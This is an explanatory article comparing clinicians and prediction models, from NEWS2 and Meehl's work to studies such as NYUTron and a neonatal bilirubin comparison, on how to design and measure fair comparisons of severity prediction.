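# Comparing clinicians and algorithms at predicting disease severity

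## What severity prediction is and the two ways of doing it

Severity prediction means estimating how ill a patient is, or how badly an illness will go. Doctors and nurses do it many times a day, when they decide whom to see first, whom to send home and whom to move to intensive care. Since the 1990s, hospitals have also used scores that staff calculate from bedside measurements, and more recently computer models trained on the records of earlier patients. A clinician and a model can disagree about the same patient, and a fairly small body of research compares the two to find out which predicts outcomes more accurately.

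### Severity now and severity to come

Disease severity can mean how ill a patient is now or how badly the illness is likely to turn out. Fast breathing, falling blood pressure and confusion are signs that a patient is gravely ill now, whereas someone with a cancer that will probably be fatal within months may still be sitting up and chatting. An estimate can be good for one sense and poor for the other. The two are hard to separate on hospital wards because clinicians usually measure how ill someone is now to predict what will happen next.

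Severity cannot be measured directly, so studies use an outcome proxy, a recorded event or number that stands in for it, such as death, admission to intensive care, or a laboratory value. Researchers can then check a nurse's estimate and a model's estimate against the same outcome. Every proxy is imperfect. Death misses patients who were desperately ill but survived, and admission to intensive care reflects a doctor's decision and the availability of a bed as well as the patient's severity.

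Death and cardiac arrest are also rare on ordinary wards, so researchers often pool several events to get enough of them. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*, a study of patients seen by hospital emergency teams, combined unplanned intensive care admission, cardiac arrest and death for this reason. Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, reviewed 24 studies, including one in which only 199 of 35,585 admissions involved a cardiac arrest, but 3,149 involved an arrest, an unplanned intensive care admission or a death. However, pooling counts a night's observation in intensive care the same as a death.

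A proxy also needs a time limit. The prediction horizon is the period after the prediction within which the outcome counts, and the studies that Muralitharan and colleagues reviewed used 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days, among others. The choice matters because the cancer patient above has a low risk of dying by tomorrow but a high risk of dying within the year. Clinicians and researchers also use scores at horizons the developers did not intend. According to *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power*, developers built SAPS 3, a severity score for intensive care, to predict death before leaving hospital, but Swedish units use it to predict death within 30 days. *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) as an emergency department predictor* tested a ward score meant for the next 24 hours against 90-day survival in breathless patients.

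### One patient, two estimates

Unaided clinical judgement is an estimate that a clinician forms without seeing a model's output. In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is on her third day in a medical ward with pneumonia. The nurse who looked after her yesterday returns and thinks something is wrong. The woman is paler, has left her breakfast, and answers in two or three words, whereas yesterday she talked about her grandchildren. She says she feels "not right". The doctor on the morning round hears the same short answers and puts her near the top of the list. The nurse and doctor are both using unaided clinical judgement to predict what will happen next.

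The signs behind this kind of worry are fairly consistent. In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies from general wards and reduced 170 reported signs to 37, in ten groups. Some are changes in breathing, circulation or temperature that a monitor might also detect. Others are less specific, such as a patient not recovering as expected, a look in the patient's eyes, or a nurse's conviction that something is wrong when she can't say why. Worry could arise with or without a change in vital signs. Three of the groups (the patient reporting that they feel unwell, the nurse's subjective impression, and knowing without a reason) appeared only in the qualitative studies, not in the analyses of emergency calls, which suggests that nurses' records leave out some of the reasons for their worry. Douw and colleagues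 did not count how often a worried nurse turned out to be right, and hindsight may have improved some of the accounts.

Clinicians often judge severity by comparing a patient's condition now with how it was earlier. In *Registered general nurses' health assessment practices in a tertiary hospital*, an ethnography, one nurse described noticing that "the patient is not the way I took over" and then taking the vital signs to confirm it.

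A model works from the record. For the woman with pneumonia, its inputs might be her age, the vital signs that staff enter every few hours, laboratory results such as white-cell count and kidney function, the tests and drugs her doctors have ordered, and perhaps the text of the notes. It is trained on thousands of earlier patients, more than any nurse will meet. Her pallor is missing unless someone typed it in, and Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, points out that staff record such observations in a limited and inconsistent way. Private information is what the clinician knows about the patient that the model's inputs do not contain. Orders can put some of this knowledge into the record. For example, a doctor who orders a second blood culture at seven in the morning has recorded a suspicion, even if the notes don't mention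 it.

### How a risk score is made

A risk score is a number that a fixed rule or a trained model computes from patient data to rank or quantify risk. The simplest kind is a points table. English acute hospitals must use one called NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians released the original in 2012 and updated it in 2017. Staff take six measurements, note whether the patient is on extra oxygen, and look up the points for each in the college's *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). Readings further from normal get more points, up to three each. For the woman with pneumonia, the points add up as follows.

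| Measurement | Yesterday | Points | This morning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 14 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 138 | 0 | 112 | 0 |
| Pulse | 74 | 0 | 94 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.2 | 0 | 37.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0** | | **2** |

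The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) classes a total of 0 to 4 as low risk. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for a team with critical care skills. A single reading worth 3 points also prompts an urgent review on the ward. This patient, with 2 points, needs another set of readings within four to six hours, and a registered nurse decides whether to do more.

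All five of her numerical readings have worsened overnight, but the total is still in the lowest band. Muralitharan and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of points scores, which use current readings and don't account for trends. The scores also count each measurement separately, although a fast pulse may mean something different in a patient with a fever than in one with a normal temperature. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* cites an estimate that only 59% of deteriorations come with abnormal vital signs. Hospitals allow for these limits. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes nurses who may call for help when the total is below the threshold of 5, and senior nurses who may cancel an alert when it is above.

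A trained model gets its weights from data. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, set out the usual procedure. Researchers collect patients whose outcomes they already know and fit a formula that turns each patient's measurements into a probability. The standard method for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds the weighted values to a constant, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Their worked example predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery:

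risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −2.28 + 1.27 (if female) + 0.65 (if sick after earlier surgery or prone to motion sickness) + 0.72 (if a non-smoker) + 0.78 (if taking opioids after the operation)

The constant is negative. At −2.28, a patient with none of the four factors has a 9% risk, whereas +2.28 would make it 91%. A woman who does not smoke and takes opioids afterwards, but has no history of sickness, has z = 0.49 and a risk of 62%. Decision trees and neural networks also learn from known outcomes, but they replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, so a pulse of 94 can count for more in a patient whose pulse was 74 yesterday.

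A formula looks most accurate on the patients used to fit it, because it has fitted chance patterns in their data as well as real signs of illness. Researchers therefore validate it on other patients. In internal validation, they repeatedly hold back some of their own patients, fit the formula on the rest and test it on those held back, or they use resampling for a similar check. External validation tests the finished formula on patients from a later period, another hospital or a different patient group. Cowley and colleagues recommend at least ten outcome events per candidate predictor when fitting, and at least 100 events, preferably 200, for an external test. They advise against using a formula in practice until it has been externally validated, with a possible exception for one meant for a single setting. In the review by Muralitharan and colleagues, 23 of the 24 studies used stored records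 and one followed patients forward, so most early-warning models still need further testing.

With the newest method, researchers don't choose the predictors. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how text continues, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that such models can now process detailed electronic health records. A researcher can give a model the unedited record, including notes, and ask for the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. The input then includes remarks such as "looks unwell, not herself" if a nurse wrote them down. The model may never have been trained on this hospital's outcomes, so it is at least as important as with a fitted formula to test it on patients whose outcomes the researchers know but were not in the model's training data or input.

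### Clinical versus statistical prediction

The debate over whether such numbers can rival a clinician began before computers were used to calculate them. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. He argued that the individual will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience would be useless too, since it consists of what happened to earlier patients.

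In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, used evidence to address the dispute over whether a clinician's judgment or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. According to the extracts in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Nearly all the comparisons concerned success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

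The last of these is the closest to severity. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study that compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists at predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for 90% of those who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatrists were right for 52% and 49%. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which if anything should have helped the psychiatrists.

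By 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl had counted nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences, and they reported in *Science* that the formula had equalled or beaten the clinician in virtually all of them. The most quoted figures now come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of 136 studies on health and behaviour. On average the formula was about 10% more accurate. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Substantially better meant a gap of at least roughly 60% right against 50%. Ties were therefore about as common as wins for the formula, which the summary "algorithms beat experts" leaves out. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favour, because it usually costs less.

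The formulas in these comparisons were often crude. Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas with equal or intuitively chosen weights predict a numerical outcome from numerical inputs better than clinical intuition does. This gives some reason to trust a scoring table as simple as NEWS2's.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how the comparison is set up. Meehl's problems have a few possible outcomes, inputs a machine can read, and a score that averages over many cases. Suppose 100 patients have identical entries in the record and 20 of them will deteriorate. Each estimate's score is its squared distance from what happened (1 for deterioration, 0 for none), so lower is better. A formula that gives everyone 20% averages 0.16. A clinician who has only the same entries cannot tell these patients apart. If she gives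 half of them 10% and the other half 30%, the variation is noise and her expected average is 0.17. No method that uses only those entries has an expected average below 0.16. But if she also sees the patients, and 30% of those she rates at 30% deteriorate and 10% of those she rates at 10% do, her average falls to 0.15.

To outperform the formula, a clinician thus needs information that it lacks. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten and has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted this, but wanted clinicians' hunches checked by counting how often they came true, as with any other method. The formula's advantage also depends on its 20% estimate being right, and it may not be in a hospital where patients or treatments have changed.

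Many doctors object to the old evidence because in many of those tasks the clinician read a file and never met the patient, or met them once. Part of this objection is wrong, because Grove and Meehl included only studies in which the clinician had at least the information the formula used. In most, the clinician had more, sometimes including interviews. In a study of 543 college freshmen that Meehl described, 14 counsellors predicted first-year grades after talking to each student for 45 minutes to an hour. Their average error was larger than that of a two-variable formula. Eleven of them did worse than the formula, and the other three did better by margins that could be due to chance. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the material included interviews.

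But an hour with a stranger is a poor model of work on a ward. The nurse in the invented case has watched her patient for two days, remembers how the patient looked yesterday, and is predicting what will happen within hours. Meehl warned that he knew too little about the skill of the clinicians in his studies. The older literature is strong evidence about how to combine a fixed set of facts, but much weaker evidence about how much bedside observation adds to those facts. Recent work has been slow to fill this gap. Lee observes that modern studies of outcome prediction seldom include human predictions, partly because clinicians rarely record any.

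### What a comparison can ask

Researchers who collect both estimates may want to know whether clinicians or a model predict better, which is Meehl's question. They can answer it with the error gap, the difference in prediction error between clinicians and the model on the same patients.

They may instead want to know whether the clinician's prediction and the model's each contain information the other lacks. A model can have a smaller average error than a nurse and still miss patients the nurse is rightly worried about, in which case the ward has good reason to keep using both.

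Or they may want to know whether patients do better when staff use the score. Accuracy alone can't answer that, because a correct prediction may come too late to affect care. If the model flags the woman with pneumonia at noon, but the nurse called the doctor at eight, the warning has changed nothing. Cowley and colleagues rank studies of a rule's effect on care above every test of its accuracy, and Lee calls for randomised trials. Even for NEWS, an established score, researchers were still reviewing the evidence on this question in 2026, more than a decade after hospitals began to use it, in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2) in healthcare settings improve patient outcomes*.

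## How to set up a fair comparison

The difference in error between clinicians and a model is only informative if both predict the same event, for the same patients, from the same moment. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, adds that both need comparable information and time. Few studies meet all these conditions, and some depart from them for good reasons, so readers need to know whether each departure favours the clinicians or the model.

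### The outcome and the moment of prediction

Researchers first have to choose the outcome and how far ahead to predict it. The best outcome is one that matters to patients and that the predicting clinicians do not decide themselves. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* (Meyfroidt, Güiza and colleagues, 2011) compared a model with nurses and doctors in Leuven, Belgium, at predicting when patients would leave intensive care after planned heart surgery. Senior intensive care doctors decide who leaves, so the doctors making predictions were predicting a colleague's decision and perhaps their own. The study also counted death in intensive care as a discharge, which makes early discharge a less reliable sign of mild illness, although only 11 of the 499 test patients died there, so this can't have changed the results much.

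A comparison about severity that uses readmission as the outcome should count only unplanned returns. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a language model called NYUTron on the notes of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. It predicted from the discharge summary whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days for any reason, planned or not. Six physicians later reviewed 100 readmissions that the model had correctly predicted, and only 61 were unplanned. The model had given the planned ones an average probability of 82% and the unplanned ones 32%. A return for the next round of chemotherapy, for example, is easy to predict from a summary that mentions it, but reveals little about whether the patient is getting worse.

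Clinicians and the model should also predict at the same moment, and the model should use only information available by then. This is easy to get wrong with stored records because a timestamp may not show when a result became available. For example, a nurse may take a blood sample at seven and the laboratory may report the result at half past nine. If the database files the result under seven, a model meant to predict at eight will use a number that nobody on the ward had yet. Ideally, the prediction also comes before clinical recognition, when the care team first suspects trouble, so that the record contains no orders that reflect their suspicion.

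### Patients and clinicians

The comparison should include only patients for whom staff would use the prediction, preferably every such patient over some period. *Machine learning versus physicians’ prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019) compared physicians with a model in five intensive care units and considered only patients who did not have kidney injury on admission. Including patients who did would have given both the physicians and the model credit for recognizing injuries that had already happened.

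The patients should also be new to the model, and preferably more recent than its training data. NYUTron's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it) was 0.84 on unseen notes from the same years as its training notes and 0.80 on later ones. Jiang and colleagues gave physicians cases from the earlier period, which slightly favoured the model.

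A fair comparison uses the clinicians who would make the prediction in practice. Jiang and colleagues recruited three attending neurosurgeons (fully qualified specialists), two neurosurgery residents (doctors in specialist training) and one intensive care resident. The notes came from departments across the hospital group, so the neurosurgeons may well have been judging other specialists' patients.

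A study should report each clinician's result as well as the average, because an average can hide the effect of experience. The six physicians as a group did worse than NYUTron, but Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, said that the most senior of them had "superhuman performance" and beat the model, according to the news site Freethink. Ideally, a study should also cover more than one hospital. Cowley and colleagues pass on the advice to repeat the comparison in several settings, since a rule may beat clinicians in one place and do no better than them in another.

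### What each side may see

Information parity means that the clinician and the model work from the same facts about the patient. It suits Meehl's question of who combines a given set of facts better. A hospital that wants to know whether a model predicts better than its own staff needs a different comparison, because staff also see and talk to the patient. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article about diagnosis, accepts studies that restrict doctors to text, as long as the researchers openly present them as tests of doctors under a handicap.

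A study of COVID-19 shows how severe the handicap can be. Lazzarini, Filippoupolitis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model on Real World Data for predicting progression*, trained a model on American insurance claims to predict acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, within four months of infection. Five clinicians then received a list of earlier diagnoses for each of 100 patients and marked those they expected to develop it. They had no oxygen levels, symptoms or chest images. They may not have had the patients' ages either, since the paper describes their material only as diagnoses, yet age was the most important predictor in the full model.

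The model did as well as the clinicians or better, which is reasonable evidence that it can predict severity from a list of diagnoses about as well as a doctor can. That is useful to an insurer that wants to screen millions of people it will never examine. But the result is not evidence of how the model would compare with a doctor who can examine the patient.

Some studies instead give clinicians more information than the model. *Rapid prediction of hemorrhagic transformation after endovascular thrombectomy*, a 2026 study of bleeding in the brain after doctors remove a clot, gave three neuroradiologists the same clinical variables as the model. The neuroradiologists also saw the whole brain scan, as they normally would, while the model used only selected slices. The NYUTron physicians could read each full discharge summary, while the model processed only the first 512 word fragments. Both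 differences are acceptable as long as the researchers report them.

### How to put the question, and who stays blind

A yes-or-no question is quick and resembles many real decisions, but the answer doesn't show how sure the clinician is. One physician may say yes to readmission at a risk of 20% and another only above 50%. For NYUTron, a predicted risk of 7% or more counted as a yes. The researchers chose that threshold because it caught more than 80% of readmissions in earlier data, but the physicians had no such target. Cowley and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that differences between prediction rules and clinical judgement probably come from different thresholds for saying yes.

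Researchers can reduce this problem by matching clinicians and the algorithm on one measure and comparing them on another. Lazzarini and colleagues matched them on precision (the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and compared their sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged). The clinician with the highest precision reached 65%, with a sensitivity of 56%. At the same precision, the model's sensitivity was 62%, which means it flagged three more of the 50 patients with the outcome.

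Asking for a probability avoids the hidden threshold and lets researchers check calibration as well as ranking, but it takes more effort, and few clinicians are used to expressing a judgment as a percentage. Asking for a value, such as a laboratory result or a date, lets researchers calculate a mean absolute error. Meyfroidt and colleagues asked for a probability and a date. Their date question was "on what day will this patient be able to leave the ICU?", whereas the model predicted when patients actually left. In Leuven a ward bed was always available on the day a patient was ready, so the two dates should be nearly the same. In a hospital with a shortage of beds, a nurse could correctly predict when a patient would be ready and still be marked wrong because the patient left later.

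Clinicians must be blinded to the model's output until they have made their own predictions, so that their judgement is unaided. In a bedside study, the rest of the care team should not see the output either, because they might act on it and change the outcome. Anyone who judges whether the outcome occurred should not know either prediction. This matters more for outcomes that require judgement, such as respiratory failure, than for death. The researchers should fix the model and its cut-off before they look at the test patients' outcomes.

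A study in which clinicians work from charts should also avoid giving them hints about the outcomes. The NYUTron survey followed each readmitted case with questions about the readmission, along with the admission note from the second stay. A physician who worked through the cases in order could have noticed that about half of the patients were readmitted, far more than in ordinary practice, and started predicting readmission more often.

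### At the bedside or from the chart

Most of these choices depend on which of two study designs researchers use. They can ask clinicians to make predictions about their own patients during care, or they can give clinicians old records and ask them to predict what happened next.

| | During care, at the bedside | Later, from a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Clinicians have private information from seeing the patient, which favours them | Clinicians have only the record, which favours the model |
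| Time | Clinicians answer between other tasks, which favours the model | Clinicians can usually take as long as they like, which favours them |
| Missing answers | Clinicians can skip or postpone hard patients, which favours them | Clinicians normally answer every case |
| Number of outcomes | Outcomes occur at their natural rate, so the study must be large | Researchers can select extra patients with the outcome |

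The bedside design is closer to the decision a hospital faces, but it counts a nurse's correct worry as a false alarm if she calls for help and the help works. The table leaves out this problem.

The Leuven study is an example of the bedside design. Four hours after a patient's admission, when the model made its prediction, a window with the two questions popped up for the first nurse and the first doctor to open the record. They could dismiss it, but it returned every 15 minutes. The researchers accepted answers for another two hours, so clinicians could have observed the patient for up to six hours, while the model had only four hours of data. Nurses answered in time for 396 of the 499 patients, and doctors for only 159. Meyfroidt and colleagues suspect that clinicians put off answering for patients they found hard to predict, which would have left them with an easier set.

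The results weakly support that suspicion. The model's AUROC for discharge on the day after surgery was 0.758 for all 499 patients, 0.769 for those with an answer from a nurse and 0.777 for those with an answer from a doctor. The patients with answers seem to have been slightly easier for the model as well.

Extra time and easier patients both favour the clinicians, yet the nurses still did worse than the model on the same patients (0.695 against 0.769), which makes that finding more convincing. The doctors reached 0.758 against the model's 0.777, a gap that chance could easily produce with 159 patients. But the doctors had the same advantages as the nurses, so it would be rash to conclude that they matched the model. Researchers can limit these problems by recording when each clinician answers, rerunning the model on the data available at that minute, and reporting how the model did on the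 patients whom clinicians skipped.

### Samples with extra outcomes or hard cases

Chart studies often include a higher proportion of patients with the outcome than a ward would see, so that clinicians have fewer charts to review. If 11% of patients return within 30 days, a study needs about 900 charts to include 100 readmissions. At five minutes a chart, those would take each clinician 75 hours. A set of 100 readmitted patients and 100 others would take about 17 hours.

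This enrichment leaves sensitivity unchanged on average if the researchers choose at random among the patients with the outcome. It also leaves specificity, the share of patients without the outcome who rightly get no flag, unchanged on average if they choose at random among those patients. Precision, calibration and the Brier score change a great deal because they depend on how common the outcome is.

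In the COVID-19 study, 10,793 of 289,351 patients developed lung failure, or 1 for every 26 who did not. Among the 100 patients on the clinicians' lists, the ratio was 1 to 1. The clinician with the highest precision flagged 28 of the 50 patients who developed lung failure. A precision of 65% means that this clinician also flagged about 15 of the 50 who did not. To reweight the result, count each patient without lung failure 26 times:

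precision = 28 / (28 + 15 × 26) = 28 / 418 = 6.7%

In the real mix of patients, the full model had a precision of 7.5% at a sensitivity of 50%. Almost all of the gap between this and the clinician's 65% comes from the difference in patient mix, so comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that the clinician is nearly nine times as precise.

The general rule is to weight each patient by one divided by the chance that the researchers selected someone of that kind. This corrects for the mix of patients in the study, but not for its effect on clinicians' answers. Clinicians who guess that half the cases have the outcome will predict it more readily than they would at work, and no weighting can recover the answers they would have given there.

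Including too many hard cases does more harm, because it also changes sensitivity and specificity and can reverse the ranking. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate and a model misses 100 of them. Researchers interested in difficult patients sample 50 of the 100 it missed and 50 of the 900 it caught, so the model's sensitivity in the sample is 50% by construction. Clinicians catch 45 of the patients the model caught and 20 of those it missed, a sensitivity of 65%, so they appear better than the model. But each sampled patient the model caught represents 18 patients, and each one it missed represents 2. After weighting, the clinicians catch 45 × 18 + 20 × 2 = 850 of the 1,000, or 85%, and the model catches 90%.

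If the researchers had picked cases that clinicians missed, for instance from incident reports, the bias would have favored the algorithm instead. Readers can correct for either bias only if the paper reports how many patients were in each group before selection.

### How much 20 patients can settle

The test of NYUTron against physicians used 20 discharge summaries, 11 of them from patients who were later readmitted. The paper describes the sample as random. If the true readmission rate was near the 11% that the researchers later recorded, the chance of 11 or more readmissions in a random sample of 20 would be about two in a million, so the sample seems almost certain to have been enriched with readmissions.

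The model predicted 9 of the 11 readmissions (82%) and raised one false alarm among the 9 other patients. The physicians' median sensitivity was 50%, with the same false-alarm rate. With so few patients, though, the Wilson 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%. For a physician who predicted 6 of the 11, it runs from 28% to 79%.

Because the physician and the model judged the same patients, a fair test looks only at the patients on whom they differed, so overlapping intervals do not settle whether one is better. The pattern most favourable to the model is that the physician caught nobody the model missed. In that case, they differed on three readmitted patients, and the model was right about all three. If the two were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of all three going the same way, in favour of either side, so even this pattern would be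 weak evidence of a difference.

A later trial shows how misleading such a small sample can be. Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron with the same cut-off on 29,286 discharges, and it again caught 82% of readmissions. But it also flagged about 10,400 of the 26,015 patients who were not readmitted, a false-alarm rate of 40%. The 20 cases had suggested a rate of 11%, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 44%, so a rate of 40% was already plausible. Precision was 21%, down from 90% in the small test. Reweighting the small test to the real readmission rate would have lowered its precision to 48%, and the rest of the fall comes from chance or from differences between the two sets of patients.

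Adding clinicians does not make up for having few cases. Six physicians and 20 cases yield 120 answers, but still only 20 patients. Few cases also make it hard to interpret the senior physician's win over NYUTron, which was right on 17 of the 20. If all six physicians were equally good, each with a 70% chance of being right on any case, and their errors were independent, at least one of them would still beat the model about one time in five. The senior physician may be better than NYUTron, but 20 cases are too few to show it.

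Cowley and colleagues' minimum of 100 outcome events for an external test is sensible here too. If a model identifies 82 of 100 patients with the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 73% to 88%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from a clinician who identifies half.

### What reporting guidance covers

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main guideline for papers about prediction models. Several of the 27 items in its checklist apply directly to a comparison. Researchers should define the outcome and its time horizon, report any blinding of the people who assess it, justify the sample size, explain how they chose any cut-off, and give confidence intervals. They should also describe any method they used to handle an imbalance between patients with and without the outcome, and any recalibration afterwards.

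No item on the checklist covers clinicians as the comparator. The closest one covers the measures researchers use to compare models with each other. A paper could satisfy the whole checklist without stating how many clinicians took part or what they saw. Collins and colleagues also caution that the checklist is for reporting, not for judging quality.

DECIDE-AI is the guideline for the early clinical evaluation of decision support systems. It covers clinicians only as users of a system. Researchers who follow it describe how they recruited the users, what experience the users had, and when and why the users departed from the system's recommendations. A comparison group is optional, since these early studies mostly concern safety and ease of use.

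The most useful reporting list for comparing clinicians with a model is in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, rather than in either guideline. The review recommends that these studies report the number and experience of the clinicians, how the researchers selected cases, the clinical information available and the order in which clinicians saw the cases. Researchers should also explain how the analysis handled variation between clinicians and between cases. If the same clinicians judge each case twice, with and without the model, the paper should give the interval between the two readings, because people remember cases.

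### A checklist for any published comparison

1. Does the outcome reflect severity, and could the predicting clinicians have decided it themselves?
2. Did the clinicians and the model predict the same event over the same horizon? Compare the exact wording of the question with the definition of the outcome.
3. When did each side predict, and did either have later data than the other?
4. How did patients enter the study? If the outcome is more common than in ordinary practice, look for reweighted precision and calibration. If the researchers chose hard cases, find out who found them hard.
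5. Were the test patients new to the model, and did they come from a later period than its training data?
6. Would these clinicians make this prediction in their own work, and does the paper show each one's result?
7. What could the clinicians see that the model could not, and the reverse?
8. Did clinicians give a yes or no, a probability or a value? With yes-or-no answers, check how the researchers chose the model's cut-off.
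9. Who knew the model's output, the outcomes or the share of patients with the outcome?
10. How many patients did clinicians skip, and how did the model do on those patients?
11. How many patients had the outcome? Below 100, treat any ranking as provisional and calculate the confidence intervals if the paper omits them.
12. Which side does each flaw favour? A side that wins in spite of the flaws has a stronger case than the headline numbers suggest, and a side that wins with their help has a weaker one.

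## How to measure the gap between clinician and model

Once clinicians and a model have predicted the same outcomes, researchers choose a measure of the gap between them based on the kind of answer the clinicians gave.

| Measure | What clinicians must give | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | A value, such as a laboratory result | How far off are the predictions on average? |
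| AUROC | A graded risk | Do patients who have the outcome get higher risks than patients who don't? |
| C-index | A graded risk or an expected survival time | Do patients who die sooner get higher risks than patients who live longer? |
| Calibration | A probability | Does the outcome occur as often as predicted? |
| Brier score | A probability | How close are the probabilities to what happened? |
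| Sensitivity and specificity | Yes or no | What share of patients with the outcome gets a flag, and what share of the others doesn't? |
| Net benefit | A probability, or yes or no at a stated threshold | Would acting on the predictions do more good than harm? |

### The bilirubin study

The gap is easiest to understand when both sides predict a number. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss:

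mean absolute error = (|p₁ − y₁| + |p₂ − y₂| + … + |pₙ − yₙ|) / n

Here p is the predicted value for a patient, y is the actual value and n is the number of predictions.

In *Predictive Models for Neonatal Follow-Up Serum Bilirubin*, Chou (2020) used this measure to compare clinicians with models at predicting jaundice in newborns. Bilirubin is a yellow substance that forms when red blood cells break down. Newborns clear it slowly, and a very high level can damage the brain. Doctors treat high levels with phototherapy, a blue light that helps the body excrete bilirubin, and repeat the blood test to see whether the level is rising.

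Chou trained seven models on 27,428 follow-up blood tests from babies born at four Massachusetts hospitals. Each model predicted the result of the next test, up to 72 hours ahead, from about eight facts, including the current level, how fast it had been rising, the baby's age, and how much phototherapy the baby would have before the next test. Chou tested the models on babies born from February 2019 onwards, who were not in the training data.

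At one hospital, Chou also looked for babies who had a recent result and an order for another test, and asked the people caring for them to predict the next result. They could use anything they knew, including unrecorded conversations with parents. They made 210 predictions. The table compares these with predictions from three of the models and from a "no change" rule, which predicts that the next result will equal the current one.

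| Prediction | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) | Share of the "no change" error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.86 | 100% |
| Clinicians | 1.38 | 74% |
| Simple linear model | 1.19 | 64% |
| Neural network | 1.06 | 57% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 1.01 | 54% |

The "no change" rule provides a baseline for judging the errors. An error of 1.38 mg/dL would be poor if bilirubin hardly changed between tests and good if it often changed by 5 mg/dL. The clinicians' error was about 26% lower than the rule's, and the neural network's was about 43% lower. These percentages are also easier than errors in mg/dL to compare with results for other laboratory values.

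The neural network's error was 0.32 mg/dL smaller than the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.45). All seven models had a smaller error than the clinicians, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on which model Chou highlighted.

| Role | Predictions | Clinicians' error | Network's error | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced practitioners | 74 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.44) |
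| Attending neonatologists | 60 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.37 (0.13 to 0.61) |
| Residents | 45 | 1.54 | 1.12 | 0.43 (0.12 to 0.73) |
| Nurses | 31 | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.25 (−0.25 to 0.75) |

Nurses had the largest error, but this doesn't show that they were the worst predictors, because each group judged different babies. The network also did worst on the nurses' babies, so those babies were probably harder to predict. The nurses' gap was about the same as that of the advanced practitioners, a group that included nurse practitioners, fellows and hospital paediatricians. The nurses made only 31 predictions, so their interval is too wide to show whether they differed from the network.

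The 210 predictions were a convenience sample, meaning Chou used the babies and volunteers who were available. Predicting no change gave an error of 1.86 mg/dL for these babies but 2.11 for the whole test set, so their levels changed less than usual. The network's error was almost the same in both (1.06 and 1.05). All the clinicians worked at one hospital, and the models were trained on data from earlier babies in the same hospital group. The study is good evidence that the models predicted better than these clinicians, but weak evidence about clinicians elsewhere.

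### Would 0.3 mg/dL alter treatment?

A smaller error probably wouldn't change treatment for most babies, because it alters treatment only if it moves a prediction across the bilirubin level at which doctors start phototherapy. In the American guideline that Chou used, this level rises with the baby's age and flattens out at 15, 18 or 21 mg/dL, depending on the baby's risk. A baby with a predicted level of 9.0 will get the same care as one with 9.3. Among test-set babies born at 35 weeks or later, only 104 of 2,449 follow-up results were above the treatment level.

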